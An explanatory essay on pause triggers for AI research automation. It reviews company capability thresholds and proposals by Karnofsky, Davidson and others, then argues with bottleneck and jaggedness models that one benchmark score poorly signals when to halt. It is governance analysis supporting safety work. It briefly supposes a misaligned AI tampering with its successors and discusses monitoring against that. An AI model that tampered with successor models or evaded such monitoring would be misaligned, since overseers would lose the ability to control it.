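# Why a single benchmark score is a poor signal for when to pause AI development

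## What a pause trigger is and which thresholds have been written

A pause trigger is a condition that a developer or government sets in advance and that, once met, obliges it to halt some AI development. The idea grew up alongside the safety policies that leading AI companies began to publish in 2023. In these policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each list capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company promises new safeguards or, less often, a halt. Some thresholds concern biological weapons or hacking, and others concern research automation, in which AI systems do AI research and development with little or no human labour. The automation threshold is the point at which AI does enough of that work to speed up AI progress sharply, and many proposals for a pause would put the trigger there or a little before it.

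A developer cannot directly observe whether a model has reached that point. The obvious substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks cost little compared with a training run, outsiders can often repeat them, and each produces a score that either meets a threshold or does not. Whether one such score should decide a pause is a narrower question than whether to pause at all, and the answer depends on what the score is evidence of.

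### From a test to a halt

In a pause trigger based on a test score, someone tests a new model and reads the score as an indicator, meaning a sign that the model is near or past a capability threshold. Development then halts because the developer or the legislature bound itself beforehand to stop.

A company might, for example, adopt a rule that it will stop its next training run if a model beats human experts on a set of research-engineering tasks. Running the test and computing the score are mostly engineering, though they involve more choices than one might expect. Stopping the run depends on will, contract or law. Interpreting the score matters most. The score measures performance on a few dozen tasks, each short enough to grade, but the danger depends on how fast a whole laboratory works over months, and whether work that used to take its staff a year now takes half that. Someone has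 to judge what the score implies about the laboratory's speed. The choice of threshold depends on that judgment, but a rule that gives only a number doesn't explain it.

### Why research automation has a threshold of its own

The fullest early explanation comes from Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He starts from headcount. The top teams in frontier AI research probably have no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and a model that could stand in for them might amount to adding hundreds of thousands. Progress could then run far faster than it does today, and every other danger on the list (weapons, hacking, AI systems with goals of their own) could arrive before anyone had prepared for it. He also expects AI research to fall to automation earlier than other sciences, since AI companies train their models for it, its experiments give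 quick feedback and little of it needs a physical presence. A threshold there doubles as an early sign for robotics or weapons research. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses the financial interest.)

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought adds a reason concerning rival laboratories. Today one laboratory can rule out that another is racing far ahead, because it knows roughly how many chips the other has. If AI systems find most of the improvements in software, chip counts will no longer limit how far ahead a rival could be, and each laboratory will have to guess. Davidson expects that to make all of them less careful.

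The companies give similar reasons. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that automated AI research alone could very quickly bring on all the other threats the company tracks. It adds that by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so the developer would have to treat its own evidence as suspect. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely," according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

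### Coordinated pausing, if-then commitments and limit evals

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, set out an early full version of the chain in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model fails a set of these tests by showing a dangerous capability, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and the paused work resumes only once it meets stated safety thresholds.

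The paper gives four ways to get developers to follow this scheme. They might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to do so. A single auditor might test all their models, or a law might require both the tests and the pause. The main legal obstacle the paper names is antitrust law, since competitors who agree to pause together could look much like a cartel. The pause would apply to other developers as well as the one whose model triggered it, but most company policies written since then omit this.

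Conditional pauses by individual companies took hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's September 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if necessary. He calls X a tripwire, which is the same thing as a capability threshold. By December 2024, three leading companies had published similar frameworks and sixteen had announced that they would.

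Karnofsky's own contribution was to ask how anyone would know that a model had reached a tripwire. The tests in use at the time were easy, such as written questions about pathogens. A model that did badly on them was plainly far from any tripwire, but a model that does well may still be nowhere near able to walk an amateur through making a weapon. So he proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the relevant ability that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so. For weapons, that might be a model coaching an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty.

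Designers of cheap tests can use the limit eval as a target. If a model must be able to pass a cheap test to pass the limit eval, then failing the cheap test is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the capability, because controlled tests differ from the real world, but there would be no practical way left to show it. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the tripwire and act accordingly.

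He found no limit eval for AI research as clear-cut as the one for weapons. He suggests using tasks drawn from the real work of AI researchers and mentions three early benchmarks of this kind (MLE-bench, MLAgentBench and RE-Bench), but he concedes that many of the key tasks would be hard to judge without letting them run for months on a large computing budget. He also suggests watching for a speed-up in overall AI performance instead of testing specific tasks.

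### Firing too early and firing too late

A trigger can fire too early, while the model is still far from the threshold, or too late, after the model has crossed it without the safeguards in place. If it fires too early, the developer loses time and revenue, the public loses the model's benefits, and people take the next warning less seriously. Anthropic argues that a halt can also harm safety, because if a careful company stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

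A little algebra shows how the two costs set the standard of proof. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the developer has measured, that the model is at or past the threshold. Let $E$ be the cost of a needless halt and $L$ the cost of carrying on when one should have stopped. Halting is the cheaper choice when $pL > (1-p)E$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{E}{E+L}.$$

If pausing too late is nine times as bad as pausing too early, the developer should stop at a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Nobody has good values for $E$ and $L$, the harms of pausing too early and too late, and people who disagree about pausing mostly disagree about these values. Still, anyone who thinks pausing too late is much worse should halt when they can no longer show that a model is safe, rather than wait for proof that it is dangerous.

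Some developers have adopted this reversed burden of proof, at least on paper. Under it, evaluators use a rule-out test, in which they take a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its policy, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or might be overly conservative. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same logic when it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in a coming model.

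A halt has to come some time before the danger, so even a perfect measurement of the present would not be enough. If safeguards take $s$ months to build and the measurement lags reality by $m$ months, the trigger has to fire at least $s + m$ months before the model, or its successor, becomes dangerous. Whoever sets the trigger is therefore forecasting as well as measuring, even if the rule doesn't state a forecast. OpenAI's first framework acknowledged this in its opening lines, which promised to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023).

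Forecasts of this kind are hard to express as a number. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. The company replaced it in October 2024 with informal estimates of the effect of further scaling and research, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be.

The clearest worked example of lead time is Davidson's, published by Forethought. He sets the danger threshold at AI that could triple a laboratory's pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress means getting more capability out of the same computing power, through better training algorithms, prompts and tools. If the computing power needed for a given capability used to halve every twelve months, it would halve every four at triple speed. That gives $2^3 = 8$ times as much effective compute in a year with no new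 chips, which Davidson likens to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year on constant training compute. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks to triple the pace.

His warning sign comes before 3x, at 2x. At that point, three years' worth of software progress at the old pace happens in eighteen months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. Laboratories would measure this every two months and pause if they saw the warning sign, unless they had protective measures ready. These include security good enough to keep a state from stealing the model, internal monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from tampering with its successors, and an outside body that signs off on major decisions.

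Davidson asks for three years' worth of progress in eighteen months so that a lucky streak does not set off the alarm, but an eighteen-month average trails the current rate. The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in the reference period. If it doubles every year, it is already about 3.2 when the eighteen-month average reaches 2, so the warning comes after the 3x level it was supposed to precede. If it doubles every two years, it is about 2.6 at the warning, some five months before 3x. Davidson allows a shorter window, one year's worth of progress in six months, where AI is highly likely to be the cause. With yearly doubling, that warning comes at a factor of about 2.4, which leaves roughly four months before 3x, a short time to build defences against a hostile state.

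Davidson concedes that the 2x sign fails if acceleration is sudden, so he adds a rule-out test. A laboratory might give each new model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own will not speed up progress much. The test need not measure the speed-up, as long as it is very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace. If a model passes, the laboratory pauses and investigates, for instance with a randomised trial in which a few employees get access to the model. A score does trigger a pause here, but Davidson deliberately set the bar low enough to err towards false alarms, and he uses it alongside a measured outcome.

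### The company thresholds as now worded

Anthropic has reworded its research threshold several times. Older versions set it at the point where AI compressed two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The current version, from July 2026, has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. One is that the company's models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automated research.

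To meet the acceleration branch of Anthropic's threshold, the company must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation, rather than more staff or chips, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold "effective scaleup", while a year at double the rate brings something like 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not reliably produce twice the progress.

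The July revision settled how to treat a case where AI tools do a great deal of the research but other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a flat trend may well stay flat. A company could therefore hand over most of its research to AI without meeting the acceleration branch, and only full substitution would count as a crossing. Anthropic writes in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." The word "expect" has since proved important too, because Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Shortly before that, the evaluation nonprofit METR had judged an earlier crossing plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).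 The wording may change again, since Anthropic was by then considering an update to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels. A model reaches High when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators defines this level. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation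 of its approach in May 2026, and in August it announced plans to revise it.

OpenAI's lagging indicator is an example of a threshold that triggers too late. At five times the 2024 pace, each month spent waiting for confirmation brings five months of progress at the 2024 rate, and seven months bring almost three years' worth. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism and adds that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The post proposes replacing OpenAI's threshold with a halt once models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled human two months.

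Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, include two for machine-learning research. A model reaches one when people have used it to accelerate AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. It reaches the other when it could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. These closely resemble Anthropic's two branches and Karnofsky's earlier tripwire, which combined full replacement of a top company's research teams with a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022–2024.

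Anthropic's 2x, Davidson's 3x and OpenAI's 5x can't be ranked by strictness from the multipliers alone, because they measure different things. Anthropic counts all progress, including what comes from buying more chips, while Davidson counts only software. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, chips and software contribute a factor of three each. If software then runs at triple speed and chip growth stays the same, the year's gain is $3 \times 3^3 = 81$ times, which is Anthropic's figure for doubled progress. On those numbers, Davidson's danger line and Anthropic's threshold are the same, and Davidson's 2x warning corresponds to 1.5x overall progress. OpenAI's threshold, progress in a fifth of the time, seems to come later than either. Its baseline is 2024, when progress may already have been quicker than in Davidson's reference years.

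### Outcomes, abilities and scores

These thresholds are of three kinds. An outcome threshold is based on how fast AI is progressing. An ability threshold is based on what a model can do, usually compared with human staff. A score threshold is a number on a named test.

| Threshold | Kind | What crossing it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability, worded as an effect on staff | Tighter security |
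| OpenAI, Critical (superhuman research agent) | Ability | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (a fifth of the time) | Outcome | The same halt |
| Anthropic, full substitution | Ability | Safety goals; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Outcome | The same |
| Google DeepMind, automated team | Ability | Safeguards |
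| Google DeepMind, accelerated progress | Outcome | Safeguards |
| Davidson, 2x software progress | Outcome | Pause unless protections are in place |
| Davidson, ten research tasks | Score | Pause unless protections are in place |
| LessWrong post, two-month tasks | Score | Halt |

All three companies describe their research thresholds in words, none of which includes a benchmark score. They treat a score as one piece of evidence of whether a model has met the description. OpenAI uses its tests to "indicate when the identified capability thresholds may have been reached", and a committee of its leaders then makes a recommendation that management can reject. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on the risk assessment.

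Outcome thresholds are closest to the danger, but a developer can measure outcomes only after some of the acceleration has happened. Ability thresholds can be met earlier, but "fully substitute for our researchers" has no agreed test, and the people best placed to judge it work for the company that would have to stop. The LessWrong post objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that no external evaluator had examined. A benchmark score is the only one of the three that an outsider can check without taking the company's word, which is most of its appeal as a pause trigger. But the outsider loses the connection to the danger, or at least has to argue for it separately.

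### Which thresholds oblige a halt

Few written thresholds commit a developer to pausing. Until February 2026, Anthropic had the strongest general promise, which was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Even under that policy, crossing a research threshold did not automatically mean stopping. The lower of its two research thresholds was for models able to automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it required what Anthropic calls an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them.

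Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits at the research threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. These include ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work that AI systems search for problems, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets for grading itself, not hard commitments.

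An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and that its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither case covers a close race among companies with uneven safeguards, which is the situation people worry about most.

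Critics have read this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of grievances in which Nathan Calvin says the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop." That is a fair description of what binds the company, but Anthropic keeps the option to do either and writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. It used that option in November 2026, when it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and announced a waiting period before new models may work on their successors, a step that The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported as the company's own initiative.

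OpenAI's Critical level is the only company threshold for research automation that uses the word "halt". OpenAI writes that it will halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written its own standard. A commentator in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, though the framework does separately require safeguards during the development of any Critical model. OpenAI, too, makes an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

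No model has publicly triggered the self-improvement version of this halt, but the hacking version, which uses the same wording, has been tested in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for stricter isolation from the internet. Smaller training runs continued, as did some Astra training that already met the new security rules. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the signs from Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face,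 so the threshold alone does not explain even this partial pause. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical level and set out the safeguards under which it would release the model.

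## Uneven capabilities and why an average score hides them

The company thresholds for research automation describe the work of an entire research staff, while a benchmark covers one or two parts of that work. A score can't reliably stand in for the threshold, because a model that excels at those parts may be poor at the rest. Today's AI systems perform at expert level on some tasks and fail at others that look as easy or easier, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the word to the leading general-purpose systems, which excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

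### Where the term came from

The word "jagged" entered the field through an experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the idea of a "jagged technology frontier", meaning that AI help improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others, even when the tasks belong to the same job and seem similarly difficult. The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

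*Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), an online summary, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants developed and marketed a new product, a job with 18 subtasks. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that scored about 40% higher for quality. Other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed for the AI to get wrong. Solving it required combining information from a spreadsheet and interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with between 60% and 71% of those with AI.

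Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, so those figures are out of date, but averaging is still a problem. Averaging GPT-4's results on the two jobs would have hidden what a manager needed to know, which was where not to use it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) formalizes the idea that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies by task and users can't tell where it is reliable.

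### Measuring the unevenness

The fullest proposal for measuring jaggedness is *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by nine researchers at Google DeepMind. It begins with a list of tasks, which might cover cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks people actually use AI for. Each choice has a drawback. A list of cognitive abilities has only ten to twenty entries, but nobody has shown that a model that passes tests of them will do well at practical work. Lists of professional skills can have as many as 14,000 entries. Usage data are available only after people have started using the system.

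For each task $i$, they compare the model's score $x_i$ with the average human score $\mu_i$ and express the gap in human standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\mathrm{SD}_i}.$$

They then cap $z_i$ at some limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman result does not swamp everything else. The capped values, side by side, make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of those values:

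$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

A model has $J = 0$ if it beats people by the same margin at every task, or trails them by the same margin at every task. People are uneven too, so the baseline is a population rather than a single person.

Morris and colleagues work through one example, using a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Mathematics, $z$ | Visual puzzles, $z$ | Average | $J$ |
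|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across the two tasks was half a standard deviation above the human mean, but it ranked in about the top 3% of the contest's human entrants at mathematics and in about the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles.

That example is also the paper's only empirical content, because Morris and colleagues propose a method and leave measuring real models to others. They read the fall in $J$ as a sign that Gemini's capabilities are becoming more even. I am wary of that reading because both tests have a maximum score.

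A model with full marks would have a $z$ of 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, and so a $J$ of about 0.47. Any model that nears the top of both tests will look smoother, whether or not its abilities have evened out.

$J$ is also a weak pause trigger because it counts every weak spot equally. Trouble with visual puzzles raises it as much as trouble with choosing experiments, though only the second would hold up AI research. The full profile shows where a model is weak, but $J$ does not, and neither do indices that pool many benchmarks into one number. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes one such index (the ECI), warns that specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain".

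### The slowest task sets the pace

Research is a sequence of different kinds of work. Someone picks a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, interprets what comes back and decides what to try next. If AI speeds up some of these and not others, the slow ones come to fill most of the time. Let $w_i$ be the share of research time that task $i$ used to take, and $g_i$ the factor by which AI speeds it up. Then

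$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / g_i}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff began to produce more code.

Suppose coding takes 60% of research time and everything else takes 40%. Model A makes coding 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that took 100 hours now takes 45, with 5 for coding and 40 for the rest, a speed-up of about 2.2. Model B makes coding only 4 times as fast but doubles the speed of the rest. The same work takes 35 hours, with 15 for coding and 20 for the rest, a speed-up of about 2.9.

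A ranks above B on a coding benchmark and on mean speed-up across the two kinds of work, weighted by time (7.6 versus 3.2). A pause trigger based on either score could stop A and allow B, even though B speeds up research more. Even if A made coding instantaneous, the other 40 hours of work would remain, limiting its overall speed-up to 2.5, which is less than B already delivers.

So a very high coding score can come long before automation. The overall speed-up can also jump suddenly. If A learned to do the non-coding work at twice human speed, its overall speed-up would rise from 2.2 to 4, whereas doubling its coding speed would raise it only to 2.4.

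The jump in research speed gets larger as fewer weak tasks remain. Suppose research consists of ten kinds of task that take equal time without AI, and AI either does a kind 100 times as fast or can't help with it. Research runs about twice as fast once AI can do five kinds, about 9 times as fast at nine, and 100 times as fast at ten. A benchmark that gave each kind a tenth of its marks would rise by the same ten points at every step. A pause trigger has to leave time to act, but in this example most of the acceleration comes with the final ten points.

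This also explains why Davidson's ten-task rule-out test can work with such a low pass mark. A model that fails six of the ten and is no help with those six can't make research more than 1.7 times as fast. That limit holds only if the ten tasks cover the real work and take similar amounts of time, which needs a separate argument.

Great strength in one task can make up for weakness in another only a little, according to a reply in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion on a forum for AI forecasting. The reply grants that a system that chose experiments superbly would need to run fewer of them, but it argues that Amdahl’s Law is not symmetric, because a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link. It interprets the milestones of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, the same way, so a "superhuman coder" has to beat every research engineer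 at every research-engineering task, including the one hardest to automate.

### How strict the bottleneck is

The formula assumes that researchers need coding and everything else in fixed proportions. In practice, cheap code changes what they choose to do. A team might run twenty crude experiments where it used to think hard and run two. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ no swapping is possible, and higher values mean that more of one kind of work can replace the other. In a note on coding at Anthropic, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a general version of the formula, which for several tasks reads

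$$U = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, g_i^{\,\sigma-1}\Big)^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives back the bottleneck formula. For models A and B the results are:

| | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (coding 12x, rest 1x) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Model B (coding 4x, rest 2x) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The two models swap ranks at a $\sigma$ of about 0.45, so whether the coding benchmark picks the wrong model depends on the value of $\sigma$ for AI research. There is evidence on both sides of 0.45. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. If coding once took half their time and $\sigma$ were 0, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the AI, because the rest of the work could not have used more code. At a $\sigma$ of 0.3,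 an eightfold rise would require coding to be 114 times as fast and take only 3.5% of their time. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that $\sigma$ is at least 0.5.

Kwa's inference assumes that the extra lines are valuable. But AI code may be wordier than human code, and staff may be building tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions both possibilities and adds that others at METR disagree with him. By contrast, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity between AI-generated code and human review. That estimate covers a different pair of tasks, so both figures may be right.

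At every value in the table, the coding figure overstates the effect on research. A twelvefold gain in coding speeds up research labour by a factor of only 2.2 to 4.4. The effect on total research is smaller still, because experiments need chips as well as people. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that total research speed-up is roughly the labour speed-up to the power 0.55 multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, Model A would speed up total research by a factor of 1.6 at $\sigma = 0$ and 2.3 at $\sigma = 1$. The same coding score is therefore compatible with a laboratory that has doubled its research pace and with one that is well short of doubling it.

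Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build the bottlenecks into a model of the whole feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ for the rate at which it improves and $C$ for AI capabilities. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows from a 1% change in $X$. With compute and human labour held constant, progress accelerates by itself when

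$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1.$$

The first term covers how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and the second covers AI's own contribution. Because the second term is a product, a low value for any one factor shrinks the whole term. A benchmark measures $C$. Whether a rise in $C$ speeds up research depends on $\varepsilon_{\dot A, C}$, which falls if people, chips or data become the limiting input. Human labour could become the limiting input, for example, if AI agents can't judge well which ideas are worth pursuing.

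Using Epoch's index as the measure of $C$, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been increasing, but they stress that both numbers are uncertain. They also model a case in which AI systems get better at optimising AI research benchmarks but not at broader, economically valuable work, so benchmark scores climb while the effects outside the laboratory lag.

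### When every step has to succeed

The O-ring model of production, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, is related to the bottleneck formula but is about quality instead of time. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model with a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. If every step has to go right, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success.

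In a research project with ten steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole project about 35% of the time. A second model that always succeeds at nine steps but succeeds at the tenth only 10% of the time has a slightly higher average, 91%, but completes the project only 10% of the time. If the second model then reaches 90% on its weak step, its average rises by eight points and its completion rate rises from 10% to 90%.

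Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that widely used measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace when tasks depend on each other, because these measures add up the risk task by task. What matters is "the structure of bottlenecks". They also describe an effect missing from the example of models A and B. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer handles routine triage and can concentrate on difficult diagnoses. A researcher who no longer writes code may likewise choose better experiments, in which case Model A would do more for research than the formula suggests.

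The steps themselves can also change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the drafting, a person has to check the draft. If AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report in one go, a person still checks only the final report. Checking takes about the same effort however many steps the AI has chained together, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid another check.

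A hypothetical example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a job has three steps that each take 40 minutes by hand, checking AI output takes 30 minutes, and the AI starts again whenever a check fails. At 60% reliability per step, doing all three by hand is fastest, at 120 minutes. At 70%, using AI for a single step still takes longer than doing it by hand, at 43 minutes on average, but having it do all three steps with one check at the end takes only 88 minutes on average. Raising reliability from 50% to 60% therefore doesn't change the fastest way to do the job, while raising it from 60% to 70% means the AI should do all three steps instead of none. A benchmark that tested the steps one at a time would record both increases as ten-point gains.

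Demirer and colleagues find signs of chaining in data on how people use AI. AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than would happen by chance, and it does a smaller share of the steps suited to it when they are scattered across a workflow. The data cover business processes and ordinary occupations, not AI laboratories, and a language model ordered the tasks within each occupation, though the paper reports several checks that support its ordering. The result is suggestive at best for research automation, but it counts against benchmarks that copy the job descriptions of human research engineers. A laboratory that builds its work around what AI does well might speed up a great deal while its models still fail at many things a human engineer does.

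*On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, makes this point with the O-ring product. If a laboratory can cheaply send each step to whichever of human or AI does it better, output is

$$\prod_i \max\{q_i^{H},\, q_i^{AI}\},$$

where $q_i^{H}$ and $q_i^{AI}$ are human and AI quality at step $i$. Uneven ability does little harm here, because people cover the weak steps. The essay concludes that judging AI by its worst performance is closer to the opposite of caution. By the time the weakest skill reaches human level, the others will be far past it. That is a problem for ability thresholds that wait for full substitution, just as the coding example is a problem for thresholds set on a single strong skill.

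The blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes two milestones that a benchmark score would not separate. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it could make some progress there without any humans, however slowly, and "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans. A technology can be very important without reaching adequacy. Tractors can't grow food on their own, for example, even though farm yields would collapse without them. The blog suggests that AI agents clearly make AI companies more productive but would probably get stuck within weeks if every human researcher vanished, though this is uncertain. It adds that adequacy will be hard to notice when it arrives, because no company would hand its research to AI systems barely capable of doing it.

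### Whether the unevenness is fading

Some people answer that jaggedness is temporary, or that it averages out over enough tasks. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that "multiple capabilities are increasingly improving together." Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure, including harder-to-define ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same curve. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weaknesses.

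If that happened, a single score would become a better guide, because ability on one task would imply ability on the others. But skills can improve together and still be at different levels. If research judgement trails coding by two years and both improve at the same rate, it will still trail by two years next year, and the bottleneck formula depends on the level of each skill.

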